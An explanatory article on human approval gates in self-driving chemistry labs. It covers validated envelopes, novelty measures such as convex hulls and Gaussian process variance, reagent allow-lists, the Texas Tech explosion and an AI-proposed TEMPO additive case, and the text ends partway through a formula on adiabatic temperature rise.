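# Human approval of experiments outside validated conditions in self-driving chemistry labs

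## What an approval gate is and why labs use one

In a self-driving lab, software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists use these labs to search for better reaction conditions, catalysts and materials. Some of the labs have an approval gate, a step at which the platform stops and waits for an authorised person to approve an experiment. The gate applies when the experiment would use a new reagent or go outside the conditions the lab has already shown to be safe. Few labs have published accounts of a gate in use, and much of the reasoning behind gates comes from older practice in chemical safety.

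### The closed loop

A self-driving lab works in a loop, which the Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) describes for catalyst research. A machine-learning model plans a set of experiments, automated modules carry them out, and the new data refine the model, which then plans the next set. Chemists usually call the planning software an optimiser. It searches for the conditions predicted to give the best result or to improve the model most, and it accounts for danger only if someone has built that in.

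*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) calls a lab closed-loop when no person has to step in between experiments. In a piecewise lab, by contrast, a scientist carries each set of conditions from the algorithm to the bench and can discard erroneous ones. Closing the loop removes this incidental check, and an approval gate restores it for selected experiments.

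An approval gate can send only a share of experiments to a chemist, because self-driving labs run too many for anyone to examine them all carefully. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) lists a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day. One of Volk and Abolhasani's systems took about 100 measurements an hour.

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) discusses accidents that might happen as the labs take on a wider range of chemistry, from near-misses to catastrophic failures. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, lists incidents in automated synthesis, including heat releases that overwhelmed the cooling under AI-recommended conditions and misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures. The list gives no counts and names no labs, so it is evidence about the kinds of failure but not their frequency. *Safe-SDL*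 also points out that ordinary lab safety assumes a trained person in the room will notice the signs of a runaway reaction (one whose own heat keeps speeding it up) and act, but that person is absent when a platform runs overnight.

### One proposal, from optimiser to robot

In this invented example, a platform optimises a reaction in toluene in small sealed vials. The lab has run the reaction safely from 25 to 80 °C and at concentrations from 0.1 to 0.5 M (moles per litre). Those ranges, together with the reagents, equipment and scale used in those runs, make up the validated envelope, the conditions for which the lab has evidence that experiments run safely. The platform runs around the clock and makes 100 proposals a day, each an experiment that the software has chosen but not yet run. One chemist reviews the proposals on weekdays from 9:00 to 17:00, which covers 40 of the week's 168 hours,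 so roughly three in four proposals appear when nobody is available to review them.

Yields have been rising with temperature, and the optimiser proposes 92 °C at 0.4 M. Before the proposal becomes commands for pumps and heaters, a program compares it with the validated envelope. The program applies a rule, called the trigger, that determines which proposals go to the approval gate. The rule is simple in this case because 92 °C is above the 80 °C limit, but a working trigger may have to consider many variables together. The program also checks each reagent against the allow-list, which contains the reagents and operations that the platform may use without new approval. A proposal for 70 °C with the usual reagents would have gone straight to the robot.

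Instead, the software waits for the chemist's decision and sends no commands. The chemist has to judge, among other things, whether the sealed vial will hold the higher pressure and whether the reaction at 92 °C might give off heat faster than the equipment can remove it. The chemist then has four options.

- **Approve.** The software releases the proposal to the robot exactly as the chemist saw it. The approval covers this experiment and does not move the edge of the validated envelope to 92 °C.
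- **Amend.** The chemist changes the proposal, perhaps to 85 °C or to half the volume. The new version has to pass the same automatic checks, because an edit can introduce a mistake of its own, and the optimiser has to receive the conditions that actually ran. Otherwise it would fit its model to an experiment that never took place.
- **Refuse.** The experiment does not run. The optimiser needs a record of the refusal, since nothing else in its model has changed and it may well propose 92 °C again, or 93, within the hour.
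- **Ask for data.** The proposal stays on hold until somebody supplies a missing measurement. One candidate is differential scanning calorimetry, which records the heat that a sample absorbs or releases as it warms at a steady rate. Without this option an unsure reviewer has to guess.

If the chemist approves, the robot doses the vial, heats it and measures the product, and the yield goes back to the optimiser with all the others.

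Published systems include parts of this sequence. *PUDA* (2026), which describes software that connects AI agents to laboratory hardware, proposes that an agent draft a protocol, explain the intended action and wait for a person's approval before it moves instruments, applies voltage, heats a reactor or uses up samples. The type of action triggers the approval step, regardless of the lab's past experience with it. Osprey, a framework that *Safe-SDL* reviews, requires a person to approve the whole plan before any contact with hardware. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto had an expert approve the limits of a campaign, meaning a series of experiments towards one goal under one set of limits. An AI agent could then order measurements without a signature for each, although the software refused a request that the agent made before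 a researcher had enabled execution.

But Liu and colleagues stress that the Toronto checks are operational, not chemical. They control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. The group also had not tested a campaign in which a predefined condition pauses the work until a person decides whether to resume it. The full sequence on the toluene platform, with a chemical trigger and a human decision during a running campaign, therefore goes beyond what has been reported for any of these three systems.

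### Hard limits, interlocks and watchers

A lab has other ways to stop a dangerous experiment, and people easily confuse them with a gate.

A hard limit is a bound that no approval at the gate can override. Suppose the invented lab sets one at 100 °C, below toluene's boiling point of about 111 °C. The chemist then decides about 92 °C, but never sees a proposal for 105 °C because the software rejects it. *Safe-SDL* writes such bounds as functions of the laboratory's state *x* (its temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks), and the state is acceptable only if every function satisfies *c*ᵢ(*x*) ≤ 0. In the paper's example, an AI planner orders all of a catalyst into the reactor at once. A simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the planner proposes dropwise addition over 30 minutes instead, all without a reviewer. Hard limits work for conditions the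 lab would never allow. A gate is for the usually wide region between those conditions and the ones the lab has tested, where the right decision depends on the chemistry.

An interlock responds to the state of the equipment, not to the experimental plan. A thermal cut-out, for example, switches off a heater at a set temperature whatever the software commands. *Safe-SDL* gives the related example of rupture disks and relief valves, passive devices that release excess pressure even if the whole control system has failed. An approval gate cannot replace these devices because it acts before the experiment starts, and a properly approved reaction can still go wrong if a stirrer jams or a sensor slips out of place. Some processes are also too fast for a person to intervene. Flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of current, passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. An interlock,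 however, cannot recognise that two reagents should never be mixed. *PUDA* accordingly leaves the safety limits of each device to its driver, to validators and interlocks, and to lab procedure or human review, even where an agent already waits for approval.

*Safe-SDL* distinguishes a level of autonomy at which a human approves every step from one at which the AI acts under continuous human monitoring. A human is nominally in charge at both levels. If that person is distracted or asleep, an experiment at an approval gate is delayed until they respond, while a monitored experiment goes ahead without anyone having examined it.

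### Prior approval in ordinary laboratories

Chemists needed permission for some experiments long before software proposed any. In 1990, the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) created its Laboratory Standard, *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* (29 CFR 1910.1450). It requires employers whose laboratories use hazardous chemicals to write a chemical hygiene plan. Under paragraph (e)(3)(v), the plan must set out when laboratory work needs "prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee".

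The clause lets the employer choose the circumstances, so a plan that names three operations meets its wording as well as one that names thirty. The wording applies equally whether a person or a machine thought of the experiment. Another paragraph, relevant to platforms that explore unfamiliar reactions, requires the employer to assume that a byproduct made in the lab is hazardous if its composition is unknown.

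However, an employer can follow the standard closely and still write a plan that never mentions explosions. The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limit "hazardous chemical" to substances that are health hazards or simple asphyxiants, and put explosives and flammable liquids under a separate heading, "physical hazard".

### The Texas Tech explosion

Texas Tech University had such a plan when a compound detonated in front of a fifth-year graduate student in its chemistry department on January 7, 2010. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no regulatory power, published *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* the following year. The report is still one of the clearest records of how a quantity limit fails.

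The student's group made and tested new energetic materials, compounds that can release a great deal of heat or explode, for a programme funded by the Department of Homeland Security. The two professors in charge had told some students that nobody was to make more than 100 milligrams of compound, and they assumed that senior students would pass this on. Nobody wrote the limit down, and none of the students the board interviewed knew of a strict one. They thought in terms of "very small amounts", around 200 to 300 milligrams.

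For about a month, the injured student and a first-year colleague made batches of a nickel hydrazine perchlorate derivative, each about 50 to 300 milligrams. The larger batches were up to three times the limit, but nothing happened that alerted anyone. Because their tests used up material and they worried that batches might differ, they decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. (This figure is an estimate because nobody weighed the product.) They had seen that small amounts did not ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and assumed that a large amount would behave the same way. In the terms used for the toluene platform, their validated envelope was a few hundred milligrams, and they extrapolated far outside it. The student moved about half of the product to a mortar, added hexane and broke up the clumps with a pestle. He took off his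 goggles and walked away. When he came back and stirred the compound once more without them, it detonated.

The two students did not consult the professors about the larger batch, and no written laboratory, department or university rule required them to. The university's chemical hygiene plan, like the OSHA standard, provided for prior approval of procedures only for health hazards. The project's research agreements required prior approval for work with human subjects, laboratory animals and recombinant DNA, but not for work with explosives.

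The board concluded that every layer of safety management at the university had deficiencies. It found that nobody had effectively assessed or controlled the physical hazards of the work, that the professors, the department and the administration had provided insufficient oversight, and that lessons from earlier incidents had not been passed on. Its most relevant observation for approval gates was that the arrangement relied on students, the least experienced people in the group, to judge correctly when they needed advice from someone more experienced.

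An earlier near-miss suggests that the professors would have refused the 10-gram batch if someone had asked them. A student in the same research groups had confused units and made 30 grams of a known energetic material. When one of the professors heard the figure at a group meeting, the professor immediately divided the material into smaller, less hazardous quantities. The student who later lost his fingers saw this happen. The professor knew enough to stop the 10-gram batch, but the lab had no step for bringing the plan to the professor before the synthesis began.

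The CSB pointed to the Department of Energy's explosives manual as a model for such a step. The manual requires contractors to request any exemption from a mandatory safety requirement in writing. An experienced engineer reviews the request, and an approved request must include plans to reduce any risk the change introduces. The chemical industry calls this management of change. The CSB found no equivalent guidance for research laboratories, where it acknowledged that people vary their experiments every day. After the accident, a review board for the whole programme recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams. The Texas Tech professors chose a limit of 50 milligrams and this time put it on record with a university committee. The programme's laboratories also had to submit written protocols to outside experts. The university later revised its chemical hygiene plan, and the CSB (2015) closed its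 recommendation on the matter, judging the response acceptable.

A self-driving lab has an advantage over the Texas Tech group because its software doses the reagents and can compare the planned quantity with the limit every time. Nobody has to remember the limit or decide whether to ask. This works only if every change goes through the software's checks. In the Toronto campaign, the researcher approved a limit of 20 injections and about 20 minutes later wanted 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new figure was entered directly in the campaign record, outside the approval step.

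## Deciding that a proposal is outside validated conditions

The limit that the Toronto researcher raised was a single number, so software can check a request against it with one comparison. A chemistry proposal combines a temperature, a concentration, a volume, a reaction time and the identity of every substance in the vial, so the trigger has to use the lab's record of safe runs to define a region of validated conditions. There are several ways to draw the boundary of that region for numerical conditions, and they differ most on proposals that combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Reagents need a different kind of check because their identities, such as toluene or dimethyl sulfoxide, are not points on a numerical scale.

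The numerical methods come mostly from research on when to trust a model's predictions. Chemists use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict a compound's properties from its structure, and they call the region where a model is reliable its applicability domain. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, compared the main ways to define one. Process engineers face the same problem when an optimiser searches a model fitted to plant data. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, studied how to keep the search where the data support the model. Neither study was designed to determine whether an experiment is safe.

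### Four measures and one proposal

Suppose, for simplicity, that the toluene platform has only six past runs: three at 0.1 M (25, 52.5 and 80 °C), two at 0.3 M (25 and 52.5 °C) and one at 0.5 M (25 °C). Its chemists used higher temperatures only at lower concentrations. The optimiser now proposes a run at 75 °C and 0.45 M.

Rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 gives *t* = (temperature − 25)/55 and *c* = (concentration − 0.1)/0.4. Every past run satisfies *t* + *c* ≤ 1. For the proposal, *t* = 50/55 ≈ 0.91 and *c* = 0.35/0.4 ≈ 0.88, so *t* + *c* ≈ 1.78. The table shows four measures applied to this example, where *x* is the proposal, *x*ᵢ are the past runs, *n* is the number of past runs and *d* is the number of variables.

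| Measure | The proposal passes if | Computing cost | 75 °C and 0.45 M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range limits | minⱼ ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every variable *j* | 2*d* comparisons | Passes |
| Convex hull | *x* = Σ *α*ᵢ*x*ᵢ for some weights *α*ᵢ ≥ 0 with Σ *α*ᵢ = 1 | One linear programme with *n* unknowns | Fails |
| Distance to the nearest run | minᵢ ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖ ≤ a chosen threshold | *n* distances | 0.56, so the threshold decides |
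| Gaussian process variance | *σ*² − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k** ≤ a chosen threshold | About *n*³ steps to refit, then *n*² per proposal | 0.96*σ*², close to the maximum |

The proposal passes the range limits because 75 °C is below 80 °C and 0.45 M is below 0.5 M. But no past run came near this combination. It is riskier than either value alone because a concentrated mixture has more heat to release per litre and releases it faster when hot. Sahigara and colleagues point out that ranges ignore correlations between variables and empty regions within the limits. Schweidtmann and colleagues consider ranges practical when the data come from a sufficiently dense grid, but warn that they can otherwise overestimate the valid region.

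The overestimate grows quickly with the number of variables. In the example, the past runs span a triangle that fills half of the box. If *d* variables all traded off in the same way, the tested region would fill only 1/*d*! of the box. That is a sixth for three variables and 1/120 for five, so five range limits could admit a region more than 99% of which the lab had never explored. Range limits also flag some proposals needlessly, such as one at 22 °C and 0.1 M, which is slightly colder than any recorded run and very unlikely to cause harm.

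A simple fix is to rotate the axes before taking the ranges. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most, and here one of the new axes runs along *t* + *c*. The past runs cover 0 to 1 on that axis, so a proposal at 1.78 fails the check. Proposals that fall in empty regions inside the rotated box still pass.

### The convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the past runs. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Every point inside is a weighted average of past runs. In the example, every past run has *t* + *c* ≤ 1, so any weighted average of them does too, and the proposal, with *t* + *c* = 1.78, lies outside the hull. The nearest point of the hull is at about 53 °C and 0.29 M, far from the proposed conditions.

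*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) treats hull membership as a linear programming problem. A solver searches for suitable weights, and if none exist, the point lies outside the hull. This avoids constructing the hull's faces, which requires far more computation as variables are added. For a few hundred runs, the check takes negligible time compared with an experiment.

The hull can be too permissive or too strict. It covers any hole in the data, so if a lab has run a reaction at 25 °C and 80 °C but nowhere in between, 50 °C counts as inside. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore call membership of the hull necessary but not sufficient for a model's validity. But with many variables, almost everything falls outside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that the probability of a new sample landing in the hull tends to zero as dimensions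 increase, unless the number of samples grows exponentially. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) gives the same warning. *Modeling Generalization* calls the computation "ultimately useless" when there are more variables than past runs.

A platform that varies a dozen conditions could therefore send most of its proposals for human approval if it applied the hull to every condition. It makes more sense to apply the hull only to the three or four that govern heat and pressure, usually temperature, concentration, fill volume and the amount of any reagent that drives the reaction. Stirring speed and the order in which the robot visits the vials can have simple range limits.

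### Distance to past runs

Measuring the distance to the nearest past run accounts for holes in the data, because a point in the middle of an empty region is far from every past run. In the example, the nearest run is 52.5 °C at 0.3 M, at a distance of √(0.41² + 0.375²) ≈ 0.56 in rescaled units. Someone then has to choose a cutoff distance. Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules in the literature for choosing one and concluded that the choice is up to the user.

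One common formula sets the threshold from the data. *Towards a generalized toxicity prediction model for oxide nanomaterials* accepts a new compound if its distance *D* to its neighbours satisfies *D* ≤ ⟨*D*ₖ⟩ + *Z* × *s*ₖ. ⟨*D*ₖ⟩ is the average distance from each known compound to its *k* nearest neighbours, *s*ₖ is the standard deviation of those distances, and *Z* is adjustable and defaults to 0.5. With *k* = 1, each of the toluene platform's six runs is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, so the standard deviation is zero, the threshold is 0.5, and the proposal narrowly fails.

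Now remove three of the six runs and keep only the corners: 25 °C at 0.1 M, 80 °C at 0.1 M, and 25 °C at 0.5 M. The nearest-neighbour distances all rise to 1, and so does the threshold. The proposal is now 0.88 from the nearest run and passes. The formula has rewarded the lab for knowing less. For a prediction model this may be tolerable, but a safety gate needs a distance that a chemist has fixed for chemical reasons, or at least a cap on the computed one. (The hull is the same triangle in both cases and rejects the proposal both times.)

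Distance also depends on how the lab scales its variables. In the rescaled units, a step of 0.1 means either 5.5 °C or 0.04 M, so the distance treats these changes as equally large, though nobody has claimed that they are chemically equivalent. The Mahalanobis distance, which Sahigara and colleagues include in their comparison, adjusts for the spread and correlation of past data, but these reflect which experiments the lab chose to run rather than how the reaction behaves. The later paper *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain* (Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues, 2013) varies the threshold with the local density of the data, so that a point in a well-explored area has to be closer to its neighbours than a point in a sparse one. This suits prediction better than safety, for the reason given in the three-run example.

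Other methods estimate how densely past data fill the space around a new point. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) uses this approach and chooses its cut-off by testing it on materials known to be chemically different. A lab can seldom do the same because it would need a supply of runs known to be unsafe. Schweidtmann and colleagues use only valid points. They first test the data for holes and separate clusters. If they find any, they train a one-class support vector machine, which learns a possibly curved boundary around the data. Otherwise, they use the hull. The classifier's *ν* setting limits the fraction of past points that can fall outside the boundary. At *ν* = 0.05, up to one in twenty of the lab's own safe runs could count as unfamiliar.

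### Gaussian process variance

Many optimisers predict yield with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies a variance with every prediction. This variance is a convenient trigger for human approval because the software has already computed it. *A Parallel Technique for Multi-objective Bayesian Global Optimization* (2022) gives the formula, which starts with *σ*², the variance before any data arrive, and subtracts a term representing what the lab has learned about the proposed conditions. That term is calculated from **k**, the assumed covariances between the proposal and each past run, and **K**, the covariances among the past runs.

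How far this learning reaches depends on a length scale, *ℓ*. In a common choice of model, correlation falls with distance *r* as exp(−*r*²/2*ℓ*²). If *ℓ* is 0.3, equivalent to 16.5 °C or 0.12 M, the variance at 75 °C and 0.45 M is still 96% of its maximum after the six runs. The runs therefore provide almost no information about yield there, and a trigger with any sensible threshold would stop the proposal.

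But the software usually fits the length scale to the yields. If the yield hardly depends on temperature, the fitted length scale for temperature might be ten times as long, because a run at 25 °C predicts the yield at 75 °C quite well. The run at 25 °C and 0.5 M would then be enough on its own to bring the variance below a quarter of its maximum, and the same proposal may pass even though the heat of the reaction has not changed.

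*Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2011) notes that when the model's settings are fixed, the variance depends only on where the past runs lie and not on their outcomes. A run that nearly burst its vial therefore lowers the variance around it as much as an uneventful run would, and makes nearby conditions look better known. Optimisers also select high-variance experiments when they explore, so a variance trigger would stop many of the experiments the platform exists to do. Variance is useful for showing the reviewer where the optimiser's predictions are uncertain, but it is the weakest of the four safety triggers unless the lab trains a separate model on temperature or pressure readings.

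### Novelty is not hazard

All these measures assess whether the lab has run similar conditions before, which doesn't establish whether a proposal is safe. Halving the concentration of the toluene reaction to 0.05 M puts it outside every range and hull, even though the mixture has less heat to release. If nobody recorded addition rate as a variable, a proposal with a familiar temperature and concentration can still be dangerous because the robot now adds a reagent all at once instead of slowly.

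*QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) describes a project that used software to generate candidate scent molecules, then checked whether each was inside the prediction model's applicability domain and whether it was chemically reactive. Of the reactive compounds it identified, 81.1% were inside the domain, so a domain check alone would have let them through, although a separate hazard filter caught them. The percentage does not carry over to a self-driving lab, because the project assessed molecules that someone might inhale rather than reactions in a vial. But in both settings, distance from past data measures how unfamiliar a proposal is to the model and does not measure how harmful it could be.

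Novelty measures are still useful despite this. When a lab has no hazard data, its own uneventful runs are often its best evidence of safety, and the measures show where that evidence ends. But the measures need two corrections. First, the record should exclude runs in which the temperature or pressure departed from plan, even if nothing broke, because the envelope is meant to hold evidence of safety, and a lack of damage isn't enough to show that. Second, chemists can relax the limits in directions they know to be harmless, such as greater dilution. They need to choose these directions carefully, because even lowering the temperature can be dangerous. When a robot adds a reagent gradually, a colder vessel can let it build up unreacted and then react all at once.

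For the toluene platform, a reasonable trigger would combine range limits on every variable, a convex hull on the few variables that govern heat and pressure, and a fixed maximum distance from validated conditions to catch gaps between them. Heat calculations should guide where these limits are set as much as statistics do. The geometric checks now take little work to implement, since *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for molecular data, includes eleven ready-made domain checks, such as bounding boxes, the convex hull and nearest neighbours.

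### TEMPO, an unexpected reagent

Numerical measures are of little use when the optimiser proposes a substance the platform has never handled, yet such proposals can be its most valuable. In June 2026 OpenAI and Molecule.one, a company with an automated chemistry laboratory, reported an example. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 received an open-ended goal of improving an important reaction. It worked with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI, which turned plans into instructions for the robots.

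The reaction was Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a nitrogen compound to a carbon ring supplied as a boronic acid. It works badly with primary sulfonamides, a group found in many medicines. GPT-5.4 proposed adding oxidants, including TEMPO, a stable and fairly mild one. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited summary of the model's reasoning, describes TEMPO at that stage as an uncertain probe of the mechanism rather than a likely improvement.

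In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues compared ten oxidants on 96 pairs of starting materials. With the same amount of copper, TEMPO raised the mean estimated yield from 12.2% to 19.6%, while seven of the others reduced it substantially. A second round of experiments raised the figure to 25.2%, compared with 16.6% without an oxidant. When chemists repeated the reaction by hand, TEMPO helped in 11 of 14 pairs. Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists the coupling is named after, had tried TEMPO in this reaction with colleagues in early work, but testing it broadly and using it for sulfonamides were new.

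In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, who led this project at Molecule.one, stresses that the model was not choosing from a fixed menu of additives. Software that rejected every reagent outside an approved list would have excluded TEMPO. A platform should therefore send proposals with unlisted reagents to a chemist, and reject outright only those with substances the lab has decided never to handle.

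The model generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists reviewed the small group that ranked highest and picked four for the laboratory. Between phases, they told the model first to keep the starting materials and explore other conditions, then to keep the plan and refine its details. According to OpenAI, chemists also reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the physical equipment. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, says in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026) that humans gave final approval and made minor corrections.

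None of these accounts gives the names or number of the chemists who approved the plans, or explains what would have led them to refuse one as unsafe. The ranking criteria OpenAI mentions are tractability and novelty. Four outside experts also reviewed the preprint, but only after the experiments were over. The project is good evidence that an AI system can propose a useful reagent that the chemists working with it had neglected, and that chemists can review a shortlist of such ideas. It provides little evidence about hazard review and none about a trigger for human approval, because chemists selected whole plans in advance and each round then consisted of about 5,000 reactions.

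### Allow-lists and chemical names

A reagent check usually starts with the allow-list. In the Toronto campaign, the software had allow-lists for instrument methods and for the wells the agent could sample, but not for chemicals. The agent designed its screen using oxidants already in the laboratory, and Liu and colleagues had experimental chemists review the design. The laboratory's stock thus served as an informal allow-list. This is a sensible start, but a chemical's presence in the laboratory shows only that someone once had a use for it. The Toronto oxidants included potassium permanganate, hydrogen peroxide and bleach, which are all safe in some mixtures and dangerous in others.

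A useful entry therefore gives the reagent's name, strength and physical form, the largest amount the platform may dose, and the operations the entry covers. A lab might let its robot dispense a peroxide solution at room temperature but require human approval before heating it.

The software also has to recognise a reagent under different names. Rzymkowski and colleagues refer to one compound as 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, 4-OH TEMPO and TEMPOL. If the allow-list contains only one of these names, a program that compares text will needlessly stop proposals that use the other two. Approving the wrong reagent is a more serious error. The same preprint lists "tert-butyl peroxide", which usually means di-tert-butyl peroxide, while the model's plans also used tert-butyl hydroperoxide. These are different substances, and traces of metal decompose the hydroperoxide much more readily. A program that picked the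 closest match could approve one because the other was on the allow-list.

The usual remedy is to convert every name to a registry number, such as a Chemical Abstracts Service number, or to a standard code computed from the structure, such as the International Chemical Identifier (InChI). The software compares these identifiers and sends any name that it cannot resolve to exactly one substance to the gate. The comparison can still miss a hazard, because hydrogen peroxide has the same structural code at 3% and at 70%, though the second is far more dangerous. It can also separate substances that a chemist would treat alike for most purposes, such as copper acetate and its monohydrate, which have different registry numbers.

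Published recipes are also a poor source for the list. The text of the preprint *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* gives the amount of the oxidant Selectfluor tested as 0.5 equivalents (half a molecule for each molecule of sulfonamide), but the tables in its supporting information give 1.0. A lab that copied its validated amounts from a paper could be wrong by a factor of two, so it should build the envelope from its own dosing records.

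### Alerts for hazardous groups and mixtures

For an unlisted reagent, software can search its structure for groups of atoms that tend to release a lot of energy when they break apart. The usual examples are azides, peroxides, diazo compounds, nitro groups and perchlorates. The search takes a fraction of a second and needs no experimental data, so it works on a molecule nobody has made. At Texas Tech, this search would have flagged nickel hydrazine perchlorate at any quantity.

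The search will predictably raise false alarms. Many stable laboratory chemicals contain a nitro group, including one of the sulfonamides in the TEMPO study, and a broad rule for nitrogen–oxygen bonds would stop TEMPO itself. An alert indicates that a molecule contains a group capable of storing energy. It takes a measurement or a chemist's knowledge to tell whether the whole molecule is likely to release that energy under the proposed conditions. The search also checks one molecule at a time, so it would miss the toxic chloramine fumes that bleach and ammonia give off when mixed.

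To check mixtures, a lab needs a compatibility chart. The U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) developed the best-known one for emergency responders. It assigns each chemical to one or more reactive groups, such as acids, amines or strong oxidising agents, and predicts for every pair of groups whether mixing them may produce heat, gas, fire or an explosion. Because the chart works with groups, it can cover a reagent the lab has never used, provided someone has classified the reagent correctly.

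A chemical compatibility chart made for spills and storage is not well suited to a reaction platform. Chemists mix reactive substances on purpose, and a rule against combining strong oxidisers with organic compounds would flag nearly every well of an oxidant screen. Pairwise predictions also don't account for amounts, temperature or any third ingredient, such as a metal that speeds up a decomposition. The chart is more useful for finding pairings that a reviewer should check than for showing that the others are safe.

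Some laboratory software is already designed to apply chemical compatibility rules. *Safe-SDL* includes them among the constraints that define its permitted region. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that checks compatibility rules in simulation before any command reaches the robot. The paper does not list the rules, and its three case studies used only dye and water, so they tested the mechanical checks but not the chemical ones.

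### Familiar reagents in new circumstances

The largest correction that chemists made in the TEMPO project was to take out dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), a common solvent. GPT-5.4's final plan used a mixture of water and DMSO for every reaction in the first round, including those with ammonium persulfate and tert-butyl hydroperoxide, and the chemists worried that DMSO could react with the stronger oxidants. OpenAI does not say whether they feared an accident or spoiled results. The model had dropped hydrogen peroxide from an earlier plan, partly on the grounds that it oxidises DMSO and so threatened reproducibility, but kept DMSO with the other oxidants.

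An allow-list that checked reagents one by one would probably have been wrong in both cases, stopping TEMPO and passing DMSO. The trigger therefore has to treat a new pairing as new even when both reagents are listed. Forty listed reagents make 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and no lab will have run more than a small share of them. But a rule that stopped every unseen pair would also have stopped all 96 combinations of starting materials in the TEMPO study, which were chemically similar. A practical compromise is to approve pairings by class, for example any primary sulfonamide with any arylboronic acid, and to review pairings individually only if their class carries an alert or has never been run on the platform. This leads towards approval tiers, in which different classes of proposal need different approvers.

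A change of solvent needs the same treatment even if no numerical setting changes. Toluene is well below its boiling point at 75 °C, but tetrahydrofuran, another common solvent, boils at about 66 °C and would put a sealed vial under pressure. Tetrahydrofuran also forms explosive peroxides in storage. Suppliers often add an inhibitor to prevent this, so switching to an inhibitor-free grade changes the hazard but not the solvent's name, structure or registry number. Water content, particle size and traces of metal can also vary between suppliers of the same compound. The TEMPO team bought from several suppliers and used the materials as received, which is normal practice. Between its two rounds, it also ran out of one boronic acid and two sulfonamides and replaced them with different compounds. The trigger also has to catch substitutions like these, which were made because stock ran out and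 not for scientific reasons.

Changes in scale and equipment are easy to overlook because the recipe looks the same. In the TEMPO study, the robot ran reactions of about 29 microlitres, with 0.4 micromoles of sulfonamide, in foil-sealed plastic plates. The chemists who repeated them by hand used 5.4 millilitres of solvent and 0.225 millimoles of sulfonamide in glass vials, and pierced each cap with a needle to let air in. They used more than 500 times as much sulfonamide, at three times the concentration.

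The same recipe can build up more pressure in a larger vessel. Copper can decompose hydrogen peroxide into water and oxygen, and the model's notes call for venting for this reason. In the robot's plates, half an equivalent of peroxide could release at most about 2.4 microlitres of oxygen, which is negligible in a mostly empty well. In the larger vial, the same recipe could release 1.4 millilitres. In a 10-millilitre vial with no needle, that would raise the pressure by about 0.3 atmospheres. Glass vials generally survive that much, and the chemists ran no peroxide reactions at the larger scale. But a higher concentration or a fuller vial would raise the pressure in proportion, and the list of reagents would not show this. Larger vessels also lose heat less easily because they have less surface per millilitre.

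It is hard to list in advance every change that might matter. Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford University, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that he recommends adding a sentence to an AI system's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." Under this rule, an inhibitor-free solvent or an unvented vial that the protocol doesn't mention would go to a person for approval, even if nobody had foreseen it.

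The article reports no test of the rule, which is an instruction and so works only if the AI system follows it. A lab would do better to have separate software compare each command with the protocol, much as the Toronto software rejected a request that its researcher had not yet enabled. The rule also depends on how the protocol is written. If the instruction in the protocol is "add an oxidant", then ammonium persulfate in DMSO is within the protocol. If the protocol permits 25 to 80 °C and 0.1 to 0.5 M, the toluene reaction at 75 °C and 0.45 M is also within it.

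## Setting thresholds and choosing who approves

When a trigger shows that nobody has run the toluene reaction at 75 °C and 0.45 M, the lab still has to decide whether the proposal needs five minutes of a chemist's time, needs a week of testing or should be refused. A lab can sort proposals this way by defining approval tiers, which are classes of proposal that share the same required approver and evidence.

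Four tiers cover most cases. The platform runs the safest proposals automatically, and a chemist who knows the reaction approves the next group. A process-safety specialist, who works out how reactions get out of control, approves the more hazardous ones only with test data. The lab refuses the rest. The numerical thresholds between these tiers come mostly from chemical plants and pharmaceutical companies, because self-driving labs have published very few.

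### How hot the mixture could get

Process engineers start by assuming that the cooling fails and no heat escapes. All the heat of the reaction then goes into warming the mixture, and the increase is the adiabatic temperature rise:

Δ*T* = *Q* / *c*

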